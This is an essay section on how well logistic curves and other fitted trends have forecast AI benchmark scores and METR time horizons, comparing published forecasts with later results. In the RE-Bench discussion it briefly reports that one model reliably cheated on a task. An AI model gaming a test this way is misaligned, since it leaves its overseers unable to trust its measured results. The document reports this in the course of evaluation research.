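A published forecast is a stricter test than a fit to old scores that leaves out the latest ones, because the forecaster cannot adjust the method after seeing the outcome. In February 2025, researchers using logistic curves forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 87 percent in January 2026, but it was 80.9 percent. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, they forecast 66 percent and models reached 82 percent. The few other published forecasts also have mixed records, and the shape of the curve was seldom the clearest cause of the error.

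### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI published benchmark scores for eight sizes of GPT-3. Lukas Finnveden used them in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to predict the scores of larger models. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and rescaled each score by where it fell between random guessing and the maximum. He then fitted straight lines and logistic curves to the scores against the models' loss, and used published scaling laws to work out how much compute each level of loss would require.

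Finnveden expected the lines to overestimate progress above 90 percent and the logistic curves, if anything, to underestimate it. He didn't fit lines to arithmetic, word scrambles or ANLI (questions written to fool language models), because scores on these had clearly not risen in a straight line.

By mid-2023 he could check the trend against three larger models: Google's PaLM and PaLM-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4. He refitted the curves with PaLM included and compared PaLM-2 and GPT-4 with the new curves. He had to rely on leaked figures for PaLM-2's size and training data. The trend matched PaLM-2's scores at a plausible level of compute, but the top of the plausible range was more than three times the bottom.

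GPT-4 scores had been published for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on a set of grade-school science questions, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell short on WinoGrande and on a reading test that involves arithmetic. Its average was on trend. Finnveden had expected better training methods to lift GPT-4 somewhat above the trend, so he considered the result on trend or slightly below it. The logistic curves did not rise too slowly, despite his earlier suspicion that they might, but four benchmarks are very few to judge by.

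This tested how well compute predicts scores, not when models would reach them. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" scaling laws described how to reach a given loss with less compute. When Finnveden switched to these laws, the same benchmark scores implied faster progress, even before he added any new models. Date forecasts based on the 2020 curves would therefore have tended to be too late, whatever the shape of the curve.

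Finnveden estimated from his updated graph that reaching an average of 90 percent would take about ten times more compute, and reaching 95 percent about a thousand times more. Going from 90 to 95 percent would therefore take about a hundredfold increase.

### Caballero's objection

Ethan Caballero, first author of *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), objected that S-curves do not accurately extrapolate neural network performance. Caballero recommended the paper's formula, which smoothly joins several power laws and lets the rate of improvement change at each join.

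The paper tests the formula by fitting it to smaller training runs and predicting results at scales more than ten times larger, using data that include GPT-3's benchmark scores. The formula had a lower error than four rivals on two language tasks, each tried with one and with two worked examples in the prompt. The advantage was sometimes small, as on questions about dates with two worked examples, where its error was 0.0044 and the best rival's was 0.0048, with an uncertainty of about 0.0004 on each.

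The disagreement is easiest to see in the algebra. A logistic curve in log compute, with a ceiling of 100 percent, can be written as

p/(1 − p) = (C/C₀)^k

where C₀ is the compute at which the score is 50 percent. Near the ceiling, this becomes the power law described earlier, 1 − p = (C₀/C)^k. Near zero it is also a power law, p = (C/C₀)^k, with the same exponent k. A forecaster who fits a logistic to low scores is therefore assuming that the speed of the early climb also determines how fast the last errors disappear. A broken power law has a separate exponent for each stretch.

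The compute needed to reach a high score depends heavily on the exponent. Cutting a model's error from 20 percent to 5 percent, for example, means halving it twice. That takes 100 times as much compute if the error halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and 10,000 times as much if it halves only with every hundredfold increase.

Finnveden replied that the benchmark data looked too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. He suggested fitting a power law only to scores above about 50 percent as a practical compromise. He found it plausible that progress from the level of guessing does little to predict the later approach to the maximum.

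Caballero's formula needs more data than most forecasters have. Each additional join adds parameters, and most benchmarks have too few frontier scores to fit even an ordinary S-curve. If the upper half of the curve follows its own exponent, no formula can estimate that exponent from scores in the lower half. The objection is therefore a better reason to distrust early fits than to replace the logistic with a broken power law.

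### Six methods tested on 38 models

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made the SWE-bench Verified and Cybench forecasts described at the start of this section. They first compared six methods on past data. Two predicted the benchmark score directly, using a logistic curve in either release date or training compute. The other four used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of general capability from date or compute, then a logistic curve to predict the score from that measure.

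They used two capability measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, was a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across several benchmarks.

Pimpale and colleagues used scores for 38 models on six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error on frontier models, in percentage points.

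| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For forecasts based on release date, the intermediate step reduced the error by about a quarter with Elo and a third with PC-1. One likely reason is that the direct method has only a handful of frontier scores to fit its S-curve to. The two-step method can fit its S-curve to scores from every model, because weaker models also provide data on how scores relate to capability.

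The intermediate step did not always help, and forecasting from compute through Elo produced the largest error. Pimpale and colleagues caution that the frontier errors are noisy because there were few frontier models. Some of their test windows were also only two months long, so the table provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

The actual forecasts used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They used Elo even though the first principal component (PC-1) had done slightly better, because Elo ratings were available for almost every public frontier model.

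### What happened by January 2026

A model's score on an agent benchmark depends heavily on the software that gives it tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software Pimpale and colleagues used and 62.2 percent with the best public software, so they made a separate forecast for each kind. For RE-Bench, they had only one set of scores, which METR had shared. On each RE-Bench task, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1, and a model's overall score is its average over the tasks.

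Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the end of 2025. Its RE-Bench figure is 1.13, for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 1.04 for the same model. The last column expresses each forecast error as a length of time, using the dates on which Pimpale and colleagues expected scores of 90 percent on the first two benchmarks and 1 on RE-Bench.

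| Benchmark | Forecast, simple software | Forecast, best software | Actual best | Timing against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54 percent | 87 percent | 80.9 percent | About 3 months late |
| Cybench | 55 percent | 66 percent | 82 percent | About 6 months early |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.04 or 1.13 | 13 to 17 months early |

The conversion for Cybench works as follows. The forecast was 66 percent in January 2026 and 90 percent in December, so the logit was to rise from 0.66 to 2.20 in 11 months. A score of 82 percent has a logit of 1.52, which the forecast curve reaches in early July. (The first two timings are measured against the forecasts for the best software.)

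The forecast for simple agent software on SWE-bench Verified was much too low. Nobody appears to have rerun the original setup on the newest models, but the leaderboard that Stanford HAI used, which gives every model the same agent software, had a top score of 76.8 percent in February 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that elaborate software would score 33 points higher than simple software, but the best published score was only about four points above the top score on that leaderboard. The most likely explanation is that developers had trained newer models to do much of what elaborate software used to do for older ones.

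Pimpale and colleagues drew nearly all their data from models that predated reasoning models, and they warned that the new training methods could make progress faster than forecast. Progress on Cybench and RE-Bench did turn out to be faster than they forecast.

The forecast of 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and so were other forecasts. In an AI Digest survey of 421 participants, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88 percent. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted that the best score would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the best score at that point was 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

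Some of the survey's participants had expected scores to be near 90 percent soon, because they thought scores were on the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling. It doubted that faulty tasks had held scores at 80 percent, because it thought there were too few of them and because its own runs of many models had together solved 87 percent of the tasks. OpenAI's later audit found more faulty tasks, which makes them a more plausible explanation than Epoch AI thought.

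Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the score would reach 90 percent around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The leading models still scored just above 80 percent in February, and an Anthropic model has since scored 93.9. The score therefore passed 90 percent within the interval, at most nine months after the central date. RE-Bench reached a score of 1 about a year before the central date of December 2026. That was also inside the interval, which was so wide, from August 2025 to May 2033, that a miss was unlikely.

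The survey is a useful comparison because participants could use any method. Their median forecast for Cybench was 62 percent, slightly less accurate than the curve's 66 percent, and their median for RE-Bench was 1.1, much more accurate than the curve's 0.73. About two-thirds of them had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3 and its much higher scores. Still, the logistic curves did not clearly beat informed guesswork on these three benchmarks.

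### The RE-Bench forecast from AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind AI 2027, extrapolated RE-Bench scores to help estimate when AI would match the best engineers at AI companies in coding. The first milestone was "saturation" of RE-Bench, defined as a score of 1.5, which is better than about 95 percent of the human attempts. The record at the time was roughly 0.6.

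One forecast used a logistic curve fitted to the record scores, with a floor of 0. The ceiling was unknown, so Lifland and Jurkovic drew it at random from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The forecast put saturation sometime in 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by about half a year.

The assumed ceiling of 2.0 is higher than the available estimates. METR had estimated a maximum for each task, and Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of those estimates to get 1.67, which Pimpale and colleagues used as their asymptote. The difference matters because the target of 1.5 was close to the ceiling. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0, going from 0.6 to 1.5 multiplies the odds by 7. With a ceiling of 1.67, it multiplies them by almost 16, which takes about 40 percent longer if the odds grow at the same rate.

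In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous critic titotal fitted a logistic curve to the same scores without fixing the ceiling. The fitted curve implied that RE-Bench scores were already close to their maximum. The critic did not believe this result, but offered it as evidence that the data could not determine the ceiling. titotal also explains that the forecast seemed insensitive to the ceiling because Lifland and Jurkovic had tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the target score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the score would never reach the target.

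Lifland replied that it made no sense to give weight to a fit with a maximum near 0.5 when the human reference solutions already scored 1. He argued that an estimated ceiling was better than no fit at all. He is right about the free fit, which is an extreme case of the usual bias towards a low ceiling. But titotal is also right about the tested range, because a fair one would have included values much closer to 1.5.

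According to titotal, the simulation behind the wider forecast took the date of saturation from the forecasters' own intervals, not from the fitted curve. Lifland's 80 percent interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The interval from the fit ran from early 2026 to early 2027, but it reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling. It did not allow for progress speeding up or slowing down, or for a logistic being the wrong curve. Lifland and Jurkovic said that it did not represent their full uncertainty.

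### What RE-Bench scores can settle

Google DeepMind reported a score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Taken at face value, that score is close to the logistic forecast. If the score rose from 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.27 fourteen months later, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0 reaches 1.5 around July 2026, and one with a ceiling of 1.67 reaches it around October.

The scores come from different subsets of RE-Bench's seven tasks, however. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two tasks, one because a model could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Google DeepMind also used five tasks, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It left out the two that need internet access and kept the two that Lifland and Jurkovic had dropped, so the two versions have only three tasks in common.

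The time allowed also differed. Lifland and Jurkovic's curve was for models with 16 hours per task. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 attempts of two hours each, or 32 hours in total, and on most tasks counted only the best attempt. Taking the best of many attempts can greatly raise a score. If a single attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding an excellent solution, the best of 16 has an 81 percent chance. This effect may also explain part of Pimpale and colleagues' large miss on RE-Bench, because they did not know in detail which software had produced the scores they fitted. Lifland and Jurkovic had already suspected that those data made the forecast too conservative.

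Google's models may not have been the best available either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates from METR's published test runs, each counted as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97 percent of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62 percent and Gemini 3 Pro passed 35 percent. Pass rates don't measure how far a solution beat the threshold, so they can't settle whether any model reached 1.5 in 2026.

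The evidence is clearer for 2025. According to titotal, Jurkovic's most likely date for saturation was in the second half of that year, but the score at year's end was 1.13, well short of 1.5. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two other contributors to AI 2027, did worse on RE-Bench than on any other question in the AI Digest survey because they expected faster progress than occurred. On this benchmark, the fitted curve appears to have been more accurate than the intuitions of several AI 2027 contributors.

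### Predicting the best score for a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues instead forecast how high a score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute. They placed each of the six S-curves described earlier so that 98 percent of models should score below it. They chose this level rather than the highest score because a few models always have unusually high scores.

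They sorted open models, whose weights anyone can download, into four periods ending in March 2025. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The old curves remained accurate on four benchmarks, where the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Too many new models scored above the curve on the hardest problems from MATH and, to a lesser degree, on a test of following instructions.

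The S-curve did modestly better than simpler methods. Averaged over all the tests, its coverage was off by 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

The researchers also tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best scores were still below the old curves on most benchmarks. Mathematics was again the main exception, and scores there had risen mostly among models trained with a lot of compute.

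In a second analysis, the estimated attainable score on the hard MATH problems for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose about 500-fold on MATH and sixfold on MMLU-Pro. Since size was fixed, much of the gain must have come from better training methods and data, and a forecast based on model size alone would have missed nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

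These tests were easier than forecasting a frontier score. The researchers tested the curves only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they never predicted the results of a larger training run. Two of the three tests between successive periods used a single quarter's data to predict only the next quarter. The results are good evidence that compute and attainable scores have a fairly stable relation on some benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about when the frontier will reach a particular score.

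### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the curve, the ceiling or the assumed pace of progress was wrong, or because evaluators changed how they run the test. The next table gives the most likely cause in each case.

| Forecast | Direction of error | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, GPT-4 | None on average | – |
| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, best software | Too high | Ceiling or curve |
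| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, simple software | Too low | Pace and test setup |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench | Too low | Pace |
| Pimpale and colleagues, RE-Bench | Too low | Pace and test setup |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, RE-Bench | Not settled | – |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues, mathematics | Too low | Pace (better training methods) |

Cybench is the clearest case of a forecast with the wrong pace, as scores went higher than predicted. The best score at the end of 2024 was 35 percent, so the forecast covered the middle of the range, where a Gaussian cumulative curve is almost identical to the logistic and the Gompertz and exponential-decay curves climb more slowly. Switching to either of the slower curves would have made the miss larger, and a lower ceiling would not have helped.

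The overly high forecast for SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. A curve that approached the ceiling more slowly would have come closer, but so would a logistic with a slightly lower ceiling. Scaling the whole curve down to a ceiling of 93 percent lowers the forecast from 87 percent to 81, almost exactly the score that models reached, though refitting the curve to the earlier scores would undo part of that reduction. The later score of 93.9 percent doesn't rule out this lower ceiling, since a model can pass faulty tasks by remembering the original solutions. A temporary lull in progress on this benchmark would have produced the same shortfall.

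Together, these cases provide very few independent tests. The outcomes for SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench come from the same date and largely from the same few developers, and all three benchmarks involve writing or running code. The arrival of reasoning models could have raised scores on all three at once. The check on GPT-4 covered only four benchmarks and one model. The study of training compute has more comparisons, but many of its models are modified versions of the same base models.

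None of these forecasters published a competing forecast from an exponential-decay or Gompertz curve. Their records therefore show how well logistic curves have done, but provide hardly any evidence on whether another flattening curve would have done better. The GPQA Diamond comparison included other curves, but only after the outcome was known. Most of the published forecasts also concerned the middle of the range, where the curves differ least. The main exception was the forecast of 87 to 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark's faulty tasks make it poorly suited to judging the shape of a curve near its ceiling.

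## Does a flattening score mean that AI progress is slowing?

In Epoch AI's evaluations, the frontier score on GPQA Diamond rose 34 points in the 13 months to December 2024, but only about four points in the year after November 2025. Because the score had only seven points left to gain, steady progress, or even progress twice as fast as before, would produce this pattern just as a slowdown would.

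### From the score to the pace of AI

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* (about March 2026), the reply to Ethan Mollick's charts described earlier, presents the GPQA Diamond chart as evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time". It argues that exponential growth would mean ever larger gains, while logistic growth means smaller gains and eventually a plateau. The essay is right that the scores do not follow an exponential, but it treats a limit on the score as a limit on AI.

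Suppose steady capability growth raises the logit of the score by 1.8 a year, about the slope of the logistic curve fitted earlier to GPQA Diamond. Starting from 50 percent, the score gains 36 points in the first year and about 12 in the second. If capability grows twice as fast in the second year, the score still gains only 14 points, less than half the first year's gain.

The essay acknowledges that the ceiling might explain the GPQA Diamond chart and turns to GDPval, where scores were lower. The latest gain there, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4, was 12 points, the smallest so far, but it raised the score from 71 to 83 percent, which doubled the odds. Epoch AI also dates the Pro versions of these two models only 12 weeks apart. Gains from one model to the next are a poor measure of the speed of progress unless the models come out at regular intervals.

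### Telling a slowdown from a ceiling

When a benchmark score is near its ceiling, faster or slower progress barely changes it. The next table shows the score six months from now if its logit rises at half the usual rate of 1.8 a year, at the usual rate, or at double the usual rate.

| Score today (percent) | Half pace | Usual pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.1 | 71.1 | 85.8 |
| 80 | 86.3 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
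| 95 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 99.1 |

Starting from a score of 50 percent, progress at half and at double the usual pace gives results almost 25 points apart. Starting from 95 percent, the results are 2.4 points apart, or about five questions on GPQA Diamond, and the result at the usual pace is little more than one standard error from either.

Harder benchmarks would reveal a slowdown sooner because models still score in the middle of the range on them. In Stanford HAI's figures, the best GAIA score more than tripled between January and September 2025, while the best GPQA Diamond score barely changed. But scores on a new benchmark tend to jump soon after its release even if models have hardly improved, so fast gains on each new benchmark could hide a modest slowdown.

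A scale that links old and new benchmarks avoids some of this problem. Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, rose from 150 points for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. That is about 15 points a year, slightly above the average since the first reasoning models, so the index had not slowed around the time the essay appeared. However, the index is calculated from benchmark scores and assumes that each benchmark follows a logistic curve, so it is not fully independent evidence.

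The essay's separate objection to measures that keep rising is that developers may get better results just by letting models run for longer, in which case the trend partly reflects bigger budgets. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, while Gemini 3 Pro scored notably lower and cost $1.27. This is a reasonable point about what should count as progress, but it doesn't make a flat GPQA Diamond score a better measure, since developers can spend more on that test too.

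### A sigmoid fitted to 15 models

Time horizons are the best-known measure with no built-in maximum. In March 2025 METR reported that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On its web page of latest measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to them because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in them can produce very different asymptotes.

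In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, another name for the logistic curve, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published, so on this curve the steepest growth had already passed. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The units must be squared minutes, since every model's horizon was under three hours, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

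If a curve is fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes or hours, the last few models largely determine its shape, and the first five years of data have almost no influence. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the original estimates as 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An error of 20 percent is about one minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so after squaring, the later model's error counts about 1,000 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors would count equally.

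METR had fitted its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithms, so Ge and colleagues scored the sigmoid on the quantity its fit had minimised and the exponential on a different one. They acknowledge that the fits are not directly comparable and that the comparison "is not fair", especially as they tested both curves on the data used to fit them. Their sigmoid also had one more parameter than the exponential.

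The last few of the preprint's 15 models did show slower growth. The horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. But Claude Opus 4.5 came out that same month with a horizon of 289 minutes, and ending the series with it instead gives a doubling time of about four and a half months. The preprint does not include Opus 4.5, although METR had published the model's result on December 19, almost seven weeks before the preprint came out. The uncertainty ranges for the two November models, 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 110 to 1,268 for Opus 4.5, overlap so much that noise could explain the whole difference between them.

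### Two sigmoids multiplied together

The single sigmoid was only part of the case. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which two technologies multiply each other's effects:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is a model's capability without reasoning, and "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning training, which is zero for models without it. Each is a logistic curve in the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of those of its factors, so a new technology can keep the total rising as an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues suggest this happened in 2024. The fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base capability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. If no further breakthrough follows, horizons then level off.

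They also proved a general result for the product of any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and then hardly at all. In this simplified version, the proportional growth rate can only fall, because every factor has its highest proportional growth at the start. The fitted model can also describe a speed-up, because the 1 in the brackets lets reasoning start with no effect and then add to growth.

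The two-sigmoid model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 when exponentials replaced the sigmoids. That supports sigmoids only within this model, which was again tested on the same data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and accept that the data alone can't rule out either future. Their model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026. After that, which forecast is right depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

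### What the next models scored

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page on February 20, about two weeks after the preprint. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which were released shortly before and after June 2025. A sigmoid's inflection point is at half its asymptote, so a fit with its inflection point in June 2025 must level off near 200 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than three times that, and even the bottom of its interval is well above it. Opus 4.5 had probably passed the asymptote already, but its interval was too wide to be sure.

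The two-sigmoid model needed a longer test because it predicted a plateau after mid-2026. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the frontier horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

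That is also faster than METR's original trend. Cotra calculated in early 2026 that the long-run pace implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20 percent chance to a horizon above about 40 hours, which is roughly GPT-6 Astra's horizon. METR changed its tasks between her forecast and Astra's measurement, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of a plateau. Ge and colleagues could answer that a new breakthrough has arrived, as their model allows, but the model is hard to test unless someone specifies in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

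### How long does an unexplained trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that forecasters tend to place the bend in an S-curve at the time of their analysis. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar installations, but both trends continued. Alexander agrees that every exponential flattens eventually, as an epidemic does when few people are left to infect.

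Alexander thinks forecasters should model the causes of a trend when they understand them. For AI, those include data centre construction and the speed of algorithmic progress. When forecasters don't understand the causes, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. An observer who arrives at a random moment in a trend's life is equally likely to be in its first or second half. By the same reasoning, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of s/(t + s) of ending within the next s years. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so t is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 percent, and the chance that it lasts at least seven more is 50 percent.

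These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Alexander also states the rule in terms of the time since a trend last changed shape. If the last change came with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend was only 20 months old when he wrote, and the chance of another change within two years was 24/44, or 55 percent. This higher figure weakens the case for expecting seven more years at the same pace, but it does not forecast a plateau, because the change could be a further speed-up.

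### METR is running out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure it only with the tasks it has. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. It had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. METR reported that the newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks. In May it added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

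When a benchmark has too few tasks that are hard for a model, the model's percentage score flattens, but its time horizon becomes less precise because there are few failures to estimate it from. This is why the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is more than five times the estimate. A shortage of hard tasks could make the estimated horizon much too long as easily as too short.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the enlarged collection, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024. This was mostly because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

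Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks with only a few measured times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have assigned stronger professionals to its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

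Horizons can also grow at different speeds because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's revised figures are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the frontier crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between those two models. That may explain some of the rapid growth in 2024, but it can't explain the growth from one hour to about 12 in the following year.

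For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the judgement tasks. One task asked models to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate progress on other tasks.

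### Has progress sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed, using the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of trend to the data before a cut-off and compared their predictions for the next six months. It then moved the cut-off forward by one AI model and repeated the test.

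For three of the measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. Six of the eight candidate curves could only stay straight or bend upwards, which made the test better at finding a speed-up than a slowdown.

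WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them in training.

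Developers sped up at different times. A recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) splits the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic's jump may have come from making the same move to reasoning training a year later.

METR investigated Anthropic's progress using internal data and came to a different explanation. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR found that progress was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's help with research is probably the main reason it remains so fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the explanation because the public report leaves out the reasons for it.

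The sharpest break appears in training loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives results for 13 of OpenAI's base models, meaning models before any reinforcement learning, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it.

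This is weaker evidence of a sudden acceleration in AI than the factor of seven makes it seem. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from four to ten depending on the fit, and that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes that the break occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. If so, much of the contrast comes from comparing a lull with a period of catching up.

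Before the break in the trend, loss data would have wrongly suggested that AI progress was slowing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, the frontier time horizon grew from a few minutes to about five hours. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Developers were making rapid gains with that method.

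### How a change of pace distorts a fitted curve

A logistic curve in time assumes a steady pace, so its forecast dates are too late if the pace rises and too early if it falls. In the earlier example, where the score rose from 20 to 60 percent in a year, the curve predicted another 0.55 years to reach 80 percent, 1 year to reach 90 and 2.34 years to reach 99. If the pace doubles once the score reaches 60, these waits halve, and the forecasts are about 3, 6 and 14 months too late. If the pace halves instead, the waits double, and the forecasts are about 7, 12 and 28 months too early.

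Refitting the curve after the pace of progress changes can introduce another error. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 percent and the scores in three successive years are 26.9, 50 and 62.2 percent. The logit rose by 1 in the first year and by 0.5 in the second, so the pace halved. A logistic with a free asymptote passes exactly through all three scores but levels off at 67 percent, because a lower ceiling reproduces the slowdown. If the pace had doubled instead, the third score would have been 88.1 percent and the fitted asymptote would have been 385 percent, which is impossible.

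The sigmoid fitted to METR's data went wrong in much the same way, because slower growth among a few models produced a fitted limit of about 200 minutes. If a forecaster first uses an audit to fix a benchmark's ceiling, a change of pace bends the logit plot instead of changing the fitted ceiling, although a wrong ceiling can produce a similar bend.
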